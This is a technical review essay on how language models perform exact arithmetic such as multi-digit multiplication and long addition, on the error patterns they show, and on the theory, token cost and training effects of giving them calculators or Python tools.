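Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch on about 80,000 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so that carries ran in the order the digits were written. But a two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer network did no better, though both got about 80% of individual digits right. The networks quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third lowest, but never the four in between.

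The same two-layer network reached 100% on 1,000 new problems when the researchers trained it using implicit chain of thought. The first training examples included the working, such as the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum 408 for 12 × 34. After each round of training, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained and the network had to do the missing steps internally.

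Bai and colleagues examined how the successful network did this. In the first layer, attention at each position picks out a pair of digits and stores information about their product there. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the products needed for that digit from those positions. A linear formula could recover the running sum from this network's activations far more accurately than from those of the network that failed. The network also represents each digit as a combination of a few waves. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other.

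Based on this explanation, the researchers tried a simpler fix. They again trained the network without any working, but also required it to predict the running sum at each digit of the answer. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy.

Bai and colleagues offer little evidence for their claim that scaling does not help. Twelve layers is still a very small network, and they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after training on the task. They present that figure as a plateau, but it is far above 1%.

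Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that long multiplication is hard for neural networks because of how researchers pose the problem. Each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. Distant digits have to interact at once only because the numbers are written in a line and the network must answer within a few layers. Wei lays out two binary numbers as a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of bit (binary digit) i of one number and bit j of the other. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours. It moves the values diagonally into one column, where it adds them and passes the carries along. Wei trained the network on numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every test pair correctly at all lengths up to 4,096 bits, where the product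 has about 2,467 decimal digits.

However, the set-up solves much of the problem in advance. The grid holds every digit product before the network starts. In training, a program that applies the rules of long multiplication supplies the correct next state of the grid, so the network learns to imitate single steps of a known procedure. Wei tested only binary numbers, where a digit product is always 0 or 1. But the grid was not enough by itself. A transformer given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids, as did four other designs.

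In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) gave each number in a language model a single token containing its 64-bit binary form, the standard format in which computers store decimals. A model with 117 million parameters, trained on six number tasks and ordinary text together, got 97.8% of multiplications exactly right with this encoding, compared with 78.4% with one token per digit and 29.0% with tokens that group digits. For division, they also put the reciprocal of each number into its token. A model trained only on division got over 99% of the leading digits right before its first error with the reciprocal, and about 35% without it. Ordinary code computes the reciprocal, so an exact program does part of the division before the network starts.

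By Sutton's standard, these fixes are mostly built-in knowledge, because each gives the network something people already knew about arithmetic, such as worked steps, running sums, digit products or a binary format. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their extra signal suits only this task, and hope for a general remedy. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about their work, credits "right built-in guidance, not just more parameters or data". But while the guidance directed the successful network towards the right quantities, the network learned through training where to store its products and how to represent digits as waves.

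Large general models have also learned to do short multiplications, and none of these fixes is known to have helped. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models that had to answer immediately, without written steps. Most got over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, and Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit ones right, but even leading models failed at five-digit ones. Developers rarely disclose how much arithmetic practice their training data contains, so these results do not show that scale alone was enough.

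### Writing the steps out

A chain of thought turns one hard pass into many easier ones, but only if each written step is small enough for a single pass. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives an example of steps that are too large. A six-layer network with about 10.6 million parameters learned to break up 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It got the single-digit products and their zeros right, and it added two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to sum as many as nine terms in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit products.

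Large models choose their own steps. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier. Such working can be very long. Kreitner and colleagues measured its length for eight leading models of 2025, using 500 problems for each type of calculation. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and included decimals. The table shows some of the results with little or no reasoning and with reasoning set to the maximum.

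| Model | Reasoning | Addition and subtraction: % exact | Tokens | Multiplication: % exact | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6 | 21 | 14.2 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4 | 3,779 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Maximal | 89.4 | 708 | 87.2 | 1,820 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 74.6 | 13 | 20.2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 92.4 | 5,515 | 63.6 | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2 | 108 | 20.6 | 101 |
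| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0 | 4,761 | 42.2 | 11,901 |

GPT-5 therefore multiplied well only when it wrote over 400 times as many tokens, whereas a calculator finds the same product with very little computation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than six times as much as GPT-OSS-120B and got fewer than half as many products right. Calculations with several stages were harder still. GPT-5 used nearly 20,000 tokens to find the standard deviation of a list of two to five numbers, and was exactly right 34.4% of the time.

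GPT-5's score of 97.8% does not mean it could reliably multiply two 15-digit numbers, because many of the problems were shorter. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether companies' systems used them anyway, so they treat the scores of closed models as upper limits. This doubt matters less for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public.

### Where long additions go wrong

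Addition is easier to study with long numbers because each column involves only two digits and a carry. Bie and colleagues at Google generated 10,000 addition problems, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked each model to write only the answer, and counted a response as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it.

The six models tested were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google. The accuracy of all six fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better, but none was reliable across the whole range. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script. It still gave some wrong answers because it either did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

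Two kinds of mistake account for most of the errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together these mistakes explain at least 55.6% of every model's errors, including 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

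The misalignments suggest that tokens are part of the cause. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read each digit separately and usually shifted a number by one place. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which left no short token at the end. But the models that read digits separately made more misalignment errors overall, so doing so does not solve the problem.

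*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the carry errors occur because the network estimates the carry on a continuous scale, then rounds it down to a whole number. In 346 + 257, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 13, so the value that decides the carry into the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. But if internal noise lowers the estimate by more than 0.03, the carry becomes 0 and the model answers 503 instead of 603.

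If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of a missed carry is Q(δ/σ), where δ is how far the estimate is above the whole number and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.02, a value chosen for illustration, the chance is about 7% in this sum and would be practically zero for an estimate of 1.5. This would explain why carry errors cluster at borderline columns.

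### How errors build up with length

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry errors. Suppose a sum has n borderline columns and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole sum right only if it gets every borderline column right, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With random digits, a column and its incoming carry add up to 9 about 9.5% of the time and to 10 equally often, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of these borderline columns. If the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 borderline columns, and the chance falls to about 15%. To get 99% of 1,000-digit sums right, the model could get only about one borderline column in 19,000 wrong.

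To test whether real errors follow this pattern, the researchers selected sums, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 borderline columns. They chose p to match each model's error rate, then checked where the first carry error occurred. The predicted and observed positions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last borderline column.

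Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a less forgiving pattern. With tools switched off, they gave leading models addition, letter replacement and a symbol-multiplication task from quantum mechanics, and varied the length N. They rejected independent errors for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short problems, then dropped more sharply than that pattern allows. One formula that fits their data is

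accuracy = exp(−β × N × αᴺ⁻¹),

where β is a basic error rate and α measures how much each extra position raises it. Setting α to 1 gives independent errors, but the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. At α = 1.01, the error rate per position is already 2.7 times as high in a 100-digit problem as in a one-digit problem. Other formulas with a similar drop fit about equally well.

Both results can be true. Bie and colleagues fitted p at one number of borderline columns and considered only carry errors. Hou and colleagues compared whole problems of different lengths and counted every kind of mistake, and they put ten problems in each prompt, which may have made long problems harder. Carry errors could be roughly independent within one sum even if the error rate rises with the length of the sum. In that case, the estimate of 15% for 1,000 digits would be too optimistic.

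Hou and colleagues also found that splitting the work helps. On the symbol task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right half the time at a length of about 80. It reached the same accuracy at a length of 136 when it solved the problem in two parts and joined the results, and at 155 with three parts. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost many correct partial results when it joined them. The researchers did not try this with addition, where a carry would have to pass between the parts.

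Errors can build up much faster in multiplication because the number of digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 digit products, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. If each product had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of a correct answer would be about 78% for the five-digit numbers and 37% for the ten-digit numbers, before counting mistakes in adding the products.

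Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measure this growth by "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of non-zero digits. In their tests of models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Qwen family, accuracy often approached zero once the load passed 100. The order for machine parts, 48,317 × 92,654, has a load of exactly 100. The models did badly whether the problem came as text, an image or audio, although they read the numbers correctly over 99% of the time. The thousands of tokens of working that GPT-5 produced probably explain much of its far better score in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues.

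The mistakes in multiplication also differ in kind. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, up to three digits by four, with no room for working. The best model got 60.8% right. The noisy-carry explanation did not fit the errors, perhaps because carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1. In Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the correct parity, compared with about 44% by chance. This recalls the separate pentagons for even and odd digits in the network that Bai and colleagues studied, but Llama and Gemma models did not show the parity pattern. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a user checking an invoice by eye could easily miss them.

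### What newer models can do

Most of these results for large models come from systems released in 2025, and newer systems show signs of rapid improvement. *LLM Mental Math* (2025, updated June 2026) gives each model five attempts at each of seven multiplications, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

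According to the original results from May 2025, no model correctly multiplied the two nine-digit numbers, but this result is unreliable because the answer key was wrong. The program that produced the key had rounded the 18-digit product, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong. The author corrected the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models. The 2025 results for shorter numbers are more reliable and show that OpenAI's reasoning models could already multiply seven-digit numbers.

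The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Each size has only one fixed problem, and the nine-digit one uses the digits in descending and then ascending order, so its answer may well be in the training data. A model that was right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about 5% of the time. There appears to be no later published test of these or newer models on longer products or on the Google study's 100-digit sums.

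Models can do short arithmetic without a calculator, but how many digits they can handle depends on how much working they may write. Without written steps, they can multiply numbers of up to about three digits, or four for the best models, and even at that length they get up to one answer in ten wrong. With long working, GPT-5 got about 98% of products right across a mixture of lengths up to 15 significant digits, and the best models of mid-2026 can probably multiply most nine-digit numbers. Most of the 2025 models were not fully reliable when adding 20-digit numbers.

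These lengths will probably keep growing. If errors are independent, making them ten times rarer should let a model add numbers ten times as long with the same accuracy, but multiply numbers only about three times as long. The gain is smaller if the error rate rises with length, as Hou and colleagues found.

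## What an external program adds: the formal argument and the cost

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, August 2025) offers two proofs that a model with a Python interpreter can reach solutions that the same model cannot reach in text alone. Lin and Xu thus argue that the interpreter does more than save time, which might be all a calculator does for a model that can multiply two numbers correctly by writing thousands of tokens.

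### What counts as within reach

Lin and Xu define reach in terms of trajectories. A trajectory y is everything between the question x and the final answer, including any tool calls and their results. The model gives each trajectory a probability p(y | x).

The support of a model is the set of trajectories with p(y | x) > 0. The empirical support includes only those with p(y | x) ≥ ε, for a chosen threshold ε, so it leaves out trajectories the model would almost never write.

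Feasible support is the set of strategies that are feasible under a budget of B tokens. Lin and Xu count two trajectories as the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible if the model gives a positive probability to at least one trajectory that carries it out in at most B tokens. The token count includes the prompt, the model's writing and everything that passes to or from the tool.

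The first two definitions come from *The Invisible Leash?* by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who asked whether reward-based training can take a text-only model beyond what it could already do. The current version of the paper explains why the threshold matters. Softmax, the last step of a language model, turns scores into probabilities and never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software blocks some tokens, every model's support therefore contains every finite text, including correct answers to questions far beyond the model's ability.

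### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu's first theorem is that there is a threshold ε and a family of problems for which the text-only model's empirical support is a strict subset of that of the model with the tool. To prove this, they have to show that the tool removes nothing from the support and adds something to it.

For the first part, they point out that a model with a tool does not have to call it, so it can write anything the text-only model can.

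For the second part, they use a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new query with a random string of m bits and always gives the same answer to the same query. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's answer to x. The model with the tool can ask for it, but the text-only model has to guess, and a guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For a trajectory y* that contains the answer,

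p_text(y*) = p_tool(y*) × 2⁻ᵐ.

If m is 256, the text-only model's probability is smaller by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. For any ε between the two probabilities, y* is in the tool-using model's empirical support but not in the text-only model's.

This second part is correct, but the task depends on information that only the oracle provides. Without access to the oracle, even an infinitely fast computer would have to guess. The proof therefore applies to a tool that looks up a share price, but not to a calculator.

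Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn a text into a short string of bits that looks random. But a real hash function is a published procedure that anyone can follow. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B work through an older hash function, MD5. The calculation takes 64 rounds, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers correctly through 196 tool calls, each performing one small operation. With one provider, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Another 71 logged runs, including some aborted during development, produced no hash. A random guess at a 128-bit hash would be correct about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with more copies of the model, which voted on each operation, and the system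 could still compute the hash.

In theory, a transformer can also replace a program by writing out its steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the question is enough for every problem that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. A suitable network therefore exists, though training might not find it.

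The first part of the proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu show that adding the tool removes no solutions from the plain support, but the theorem is about the support above the threshold ε. A model that sometimes calls Python will write any given text-only solution less often. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the text-only model writes a certain solution with probability 0.012. If the other model calls Python 40% of the time and otherwise behaves identically, it writes that solution with probability 0.0072, which is below the threshold. Comparing the best possible policies for calling the tool could repair the argument, but the argument would then no longer describe the models that training produces.

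A threshold for single trajectories is also awkward, because any particular long text is improbable. A 1,000-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ even if each token has probability 0.9. Wu, Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question and applying the threshold to the total.

### The proof from token budgets

The second theorem is more relevant to absorption because it covers work that a model could in principle write out. Lin and Xu's main example is a loop that checks each of ten million numbers:

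`for i in range(10000000): check(i)`

Together with a definition of the check, this takes a few dozen tokens. A text-only model following the same procedure has to write out the check for 1, then for 2, and so on. At ten tokens per check, it would write 100 million tokens. A long enough loop will exceed any token budget, while the program grows by only one digit each time the loop becomes ten times longer. Lin and Xu conclude that the text-only model's feasible support is strictly smaller.

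As they word the theorem, one problem size is too large for the text-only model under every budget. This cannot be right, since a budget of slightly over 100 million tokens would cover the loop above. In the proof, they fix the budget first and then choose a problem too large for it. The difference matters because budgets grow, and a text-only model with a larger budget can solve problems that used to need a program, as someone who expects absorption would predict.

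The number of tokens needed to use the tool is also not always constant. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, a single line of Python solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the prompt has to contain the million coefficients and the model has to copy them into its request. If the coefficients are instead in a file that only the interpreter can open, the text-only model is missing information again. In their network search example, the written-out search grows with the number of points and connections, but so does the description of the network in the prompt, so the tool reduces the token count by little more than a constant factor. The theorem works best for problems that have short descriptions but need long computations.

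Feasible support also doesn't account for a program's running time. A short script that tries 2¹⁰⁰ combinations fits the token budget, but at a billion combinations a second it would run for about 40 trillion years.

The most serious weakness is that strategies count as equal only if they use the same algorithm. Suppose the question is how many of the first ten million whole numbers are divisible by 7 or 11. A program can test each number. A text-only model can instead add the 1,428,571 multiples of 7 to the 909,090 multiples of 11 and subtract the 129,870 multiples of both, which gives 2,207,791. Under Lin and Xu's definition, the ten-million-step strategy is still infeasible for this model, even though the model has answered the question in a few lines.

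Such shortcuts exist for multiplication too. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a chain of thought, based on the Fourier transform, that multiplies two N-digit numbers in about N log N written steps instead of the schoolbook method's N². For 1,000-digit numbers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Small transformers trained on this method multiplied binary numbers correctly at every length tested, up to 16 digits.

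Amiri and colleagues also prove that in their simplified model, where each attention head looks at a single position, the length of any chain of thought that finds a middle digit of a product must grow at least in proportion to N. They suggest that tools might overcome this limit. But a tool call also grows in proportion to N if the model has to copy both numbers into it, so this result alone does not show that tools have an advantage.

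### A version that survives

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove a result that holds whatever algorithm the model uses. Let CoT(r(n)) be the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in about r(n) written steps when the question has n symbols. For every reasonable r(n) of at least n, and every ε > 0 (here just a small number, not a threshold),

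CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)¹⁺ᵋ).

Allowing slightly more steps always makes some additional problems solvable. For example, some problems can be solved in n²·² steps, but no algorithm can solve them in n² steps.

This lets us restate Lin and Xu's second theorem in terms of problems instead of strategies. Le and colleagues rely on an earlier result that an ordinary program can imitate r(n) steps of a transformer in roughly r(n)² steps. A program therefore needs only about n⁴ steps to compute anything a model can compute in a chain of thought of n² steps. Classical complexity theory shows that some problems take a program more steps than that, but no more than n⁵. For large n, no text-only model can solve these problems in n² steps. A program of fixed length can solve them in n⁵ steps, and the number of tokens a model needs to call it grows only with the length of the question.

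So a program extends what a model can do within a token budget, even if the model may use any shortcut. The proof shows that some problems need a program within a given budget, but it does not identify everyday ones. A plausible example of such a problem is applying MD5 ten million times in a row, because MD5 was designed to have no structure that a shortcut could exploit. At 196 calls per hash, the procedure that Pai and Xian tested would take about two billion calls.

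### Hard mathematics with and without Python

Lin and Xu also tested their claim on competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reason with Python. They then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The test problems came from AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very difficult problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

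| Test | pass@1, text only (%) | pass@1, with Python (%) | pass@256, text only (%) | pass@256, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The pass@256 results for AIME differ by only two or three problems, but the difference on Omni-MATH-512 is substantial. The model with Python solved 15.4% of all the problems in that set that the text-only model never solved in 256 attempts. The reverse was true for 1.8% of the set, so in practice adding Python did not preserve everything the text-only model could do, although some of these losses may be due to chance.

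Python helped with more than calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. The gains were largest on the most algorithmic problems, but Python also raised pass@256 by about 9 percentage points on problems that depended mainly on insight. In one example, the model had to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs. In other cases, it used code to test a conjecture before attempting a proof.

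Only the model with Python had the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model in the same way, but their pass@k comparison uses the one without that training. They argue that training on text usually fails to raise pass@k at large k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues broadly agree. In one of their comparisons, a trained model solved 48 questions that its predecessor never solved, but failed on 175 that its predecessor had solved. Yet when they trained another model with DAPO, the algorithm that Lin and Xu used, it solved more problems within 256 attempts on both years' AIME exams, without any tool. Some of the 9-point gain could therefore come from training.

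### Longer computations with and without code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) separate the effect of code more cleanly by giving the same models the same kind of problem with and without it. The model has to work out a hidden logical formula one term at a time. It receives the first g terms and 32 rows of zeros and ones, each with the formula's output, and has to find the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

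Each term outputs 1 if certain bits in the row are all 1. The formula combines the terms by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them output 1. To find the next term, a solver XORs the outputs of the known terms for each row, then XORs the result with the formula's output. This gives the output of the missing term. The solver then looks for the three bits that are 1 in every row where that output is 1.

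The prompt contains all the information needed, so the task is limited by computation. The work grows with the depth, g. About half of the known terms are active in each row, so at depth 255 there are roughly 4,000 term values to compute.

| Model | Depth | Correct without code | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
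| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of server errors. Even if they are counted as wrong, the model scores 88% with code at depth 255.

A further experiment tested whether models benefit from running code or merely from reasoning in code. Koplow and colleagues had two small Qwen models solve a problem at depth 31 with a program, then gave them the next problem with that program still in context but did not let them run any code. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.4%, and three chances to revise the answer did not help.

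The results do not establish a fixed limit on what models can compute. At ten tokens per term value, the calculation at depth 255 would take about 40,000 tokens, which is long but possible. Small errors could explain much of the failure. If each of 4,000 values had an independent 0.1% chance of error and any error spoiled the answer, only about 2% of answers would be right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that accumulating small errors also fitted results on several long puzzles whose prompts spelled out the algorithm. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (2026), a blog post on an earlier version of the work, Galanti cautioned that the task is deliberately narrow and does not show how often models fail this way on less formal problems.

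Models can overcome such errors without an exact solver, at a price. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small models to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

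1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) and an answer must lead by four votes (k = 4), the chance of getting every move right is about 99%. Without voting, the model would have a 37% chance of getting the first 100 moves right. But a lead of four takes at least four model calls per move, or more than four million in total, and a few lines of Python would produce the same moves.

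### What one multiplication costs

A rough calculation shows how large the difference in price can be. Assume that a model with 100 billion active parameters multiplies two twelve-digit numbers by writing 10,000 tokens of working, about what GPT-5 needed for numbers of similar length. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The total is

10,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

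The schoolbook method needs 144 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 300 operations. The ratio is nearly 10¹³, far above the ratio of about 10⁶ that Brooker estimated for counting letters.

However, this ratio leaves out the tokens that the call uses. If the description of the calculator takes 300 tokens and the request and result take another 100, the call adds 400 tokens. An immediate answer, with no working and no tool, might take 20.

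| Method | Tokens | Operations in the model | Operations in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written working | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Calculator call | 400 | 8 × 10¹³ | about 300 |
| Immediate answer | 20 | 4 × 10¹² | 0 |

On these assumptions, long working takes 25 times as much computation as the call, rather than ten trillion times as much, because the model does almost all of the call's computation. The calculation leaves out the extra work of attending to earlier tokens, so it understates the computation that long working needs. It also leaves out any saving from reusing a tool description that the model has already processed.

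### When a call saves little

If the model can give a reliable answer immediately, calling the calculator uses 20 times as many tokens. Offering many tools adds more, because the model has to process their descriptions. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) puts a typical tool description at 200 to 500 tokens. If software sends the model 120 descriptions of 395 tokens each in each of 30 turns, that adds up to 1.42 million tokens, as many as in 142 of the long multiplications above. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that giving web-browsing agents tools generally raised their token use, especially when they had a very large library to search.

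Tool calls can also reduce accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, added irrelevant text to school-level word problems and compared plain chain of thought with an agent that had a calculator. Plain chain of thought was more accurate by 14 to 33 percentage points across three models. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest of them, adopting the format for calls lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and going through the calling procedure with a dummy tool lowered it by another 54.2. A working calculator recovered only 21.4 points. The dummy tool may exaggerate the loss from the procedure, since useless results could mislead a model, but the overall loss doesn't depend on this breakdown. The arithmetic in such problems is easy, so an exact calculator can add little.

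*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in two agents that use code to inspect images and calculate. Of the problems these agents solved with tools, 93% and 96% could also be solved by the same agent without tools or by a comparable text-only model. Tools did not consistently save tokens either. One agent averaged 445 tokens per problem with tools and 413 without. Before identifying the material of a glove, one agent wrote code that only reloaded the original photograph. These results are compatible with those of Koplow and colleagues, whose task needed thousands of exact operations.

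### Whether cheaper computation favours the model

If prices fall equally for both methods, the ratio between their costs stays the same but the difference in money shrinks. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the long multiplication costs 10 cents and the calculator call 0.4 cents. If prices fall a hundredfold, the call saves only about a tenth of a cent. The cost of installing, securing and maintaining the calculator may not fall at the same rate, so for occasional calculations it may become simpler to have the model do the multiplication itself. A company that needs a billion products a year would still save about $960,000 a year at those lower prices by using the calculator.

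As computation gets cheaper, people also attempt larger problems. With a hundred times as many operations, a model using the schoolbook method could multiply numbers ten times as long. The same increase would let an ordinary processor multiply numbers ten times as long too, so it would still do better on the largest problems.

The advantage of calling a tool shrinks if models learn to do the same work in fewer tokens. In the example above, a model would have to cut its working from 10,000 tokens to below 400 to use fewer tokens than calling the calculator.

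## How training can move a tool's work into the model

Training can sometimes remove a model's need to write out its working. Bai and colleagues trained a small network to multiply internally by deleting its written steps a few tokens at a time. Researchers have begun to try something similar with tools. They train a model with access to a tool, then remove the tool and measure how much of its work the model can now do.

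These experiments use two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the attempts that earned higher rewards. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which can be a larger model or the same model with extra information in its input.

The most direct results come from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Software usually shrinks a large image before it reaches the vision encoder, the part of the network that converts pixels into a form the language model can use. Shrinking can erase small details. A crop-and-zoom tool recovers them by cutting a region out of the original image and passing it to the model at a larger size.

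### Separating absorption from practice

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with the crop-and-zoom tool on about 15,000 image questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with crop-and-zoom. The researchers tested 21 saved versions of each model, from the start to the end of training, on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

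Let G be the gap between the two scores, so that G = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it. Any improvement in the score with the tool then has two parts:

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in G.

Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training. Changes in unaided accuracy made up 70% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL, unaided accuracy rose faster than accuracy with the tool, so the gap between them narrowed.

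Most of the 70% probably reflects practice on the questions rather than absorption of the tool, because the models improved by about the same amount when the same study repeated the training without the tool as a control. Qwen2.5-VL reached an unaided accuracy of 64.4% after training without the tool and 63.6% after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%.

Training with the tool mainly reduced the harm the tool did. At first, just having a description of the tool in the prompt could lower accuracy. When Ma and colleagues included the description but blocked calls to the tool, accuracy fell by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 points for Qwen3-VL. As training progressed, the tool less often made the models fail questions they could answer without it, but they barely improved at using it on questions they still could not answer alone.

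The model also left much of the tool's potential unused. On three of the benchmarks, there were 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool, both before and after training, and that the trained model also failed with it. The trained model did not call the tool on 271 of these questions. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. On the other 99 questions, it cropped the wrong region in 52 cases and misread a good crop in 37. A small gap between scores with and without a tool can therefore mean that the model uses the tool badly.

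### A test for missing information

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model to do the work of visual tools itself. They first had to identify the questions for which this was possible, because training cannot teach a model to read a house number whose details have been lost from its input. If the number is 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and software shrinks the photograph to a width of 1,000 pixels, the number will be only 10 pixels wide.

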